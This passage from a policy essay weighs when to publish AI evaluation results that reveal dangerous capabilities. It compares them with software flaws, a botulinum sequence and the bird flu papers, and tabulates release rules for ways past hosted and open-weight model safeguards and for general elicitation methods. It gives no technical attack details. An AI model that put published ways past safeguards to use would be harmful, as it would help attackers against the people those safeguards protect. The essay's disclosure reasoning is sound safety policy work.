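Separate defences may not be enough, even when each one is fairly good. Suppose a capability gives an attacker ten routes into a network, and each defence has a 90 percent chance of closing its route. If the defences succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten routes are closed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one open.

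But a holder does not have to make the whole capability safe before publishing a result. The risk depends on how much publication would add to what an attacker can already do. If the report describes one route and defenders have closed it, publishing the report may add very little, even though the model can still find others. The objection is therefore much stronger against releasing a dangerous model than against releasing a particular test result.

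The remedies in biology and software were also incomplete. The antitoxins worked less efficiently against the new toxin, and Microsoft's patch did not protect hospitals that had not installed it. RAND described "immortal" flaws, which are never patched because the vendor no longer maintains the product. Weaknesses in open-weight models are similar, but the lack of a patch is not unique to AI, since software researchers have also had to decide what to publish about such flaws.

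The bird flu papers had no equivalent of a software patch, such as a new vaccine. The board changed its advice because its members reassessed the danger and could not arrange restricted access. This precedent is the closest to a general AI capability, but it has the least satisfactory release rule.

| Part of an AI result | Closest precedent | Possible release rule | Where the comparison breaks down |
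|---|---|---|---|
| Way past a hosted model's safeguards | Ordinary software flaw | Release after an independently tested repair, with a deadline as a backstop | A repair may leave close variants working |
| Way past an open-weight model's safeguards | Flaw in a product nobody maintains | Warn defenders now, and review what publication would add | Users may be able to remove the safeguards anyway |
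| Finding that a model helps with one type of attack | Botulinum sequence | Release when a named defence stops the attack in repeated tests | The attacker may change the method slightly |
| General elicitation method | Bird flu papers | Share with selected readers and reassess regularly | The method may work better on each new model |

The objection holds for the last row. A general elicitation method may improve many kinds of attack at once, so no single defence makes it safe to publish. A 90-day deadline would be a poor choice because no vendor can use the time to remove the danger. Instead, the holder has to reassess the method repeatedly, and needs a working arrangement for the evaluators who use it in the meantime.
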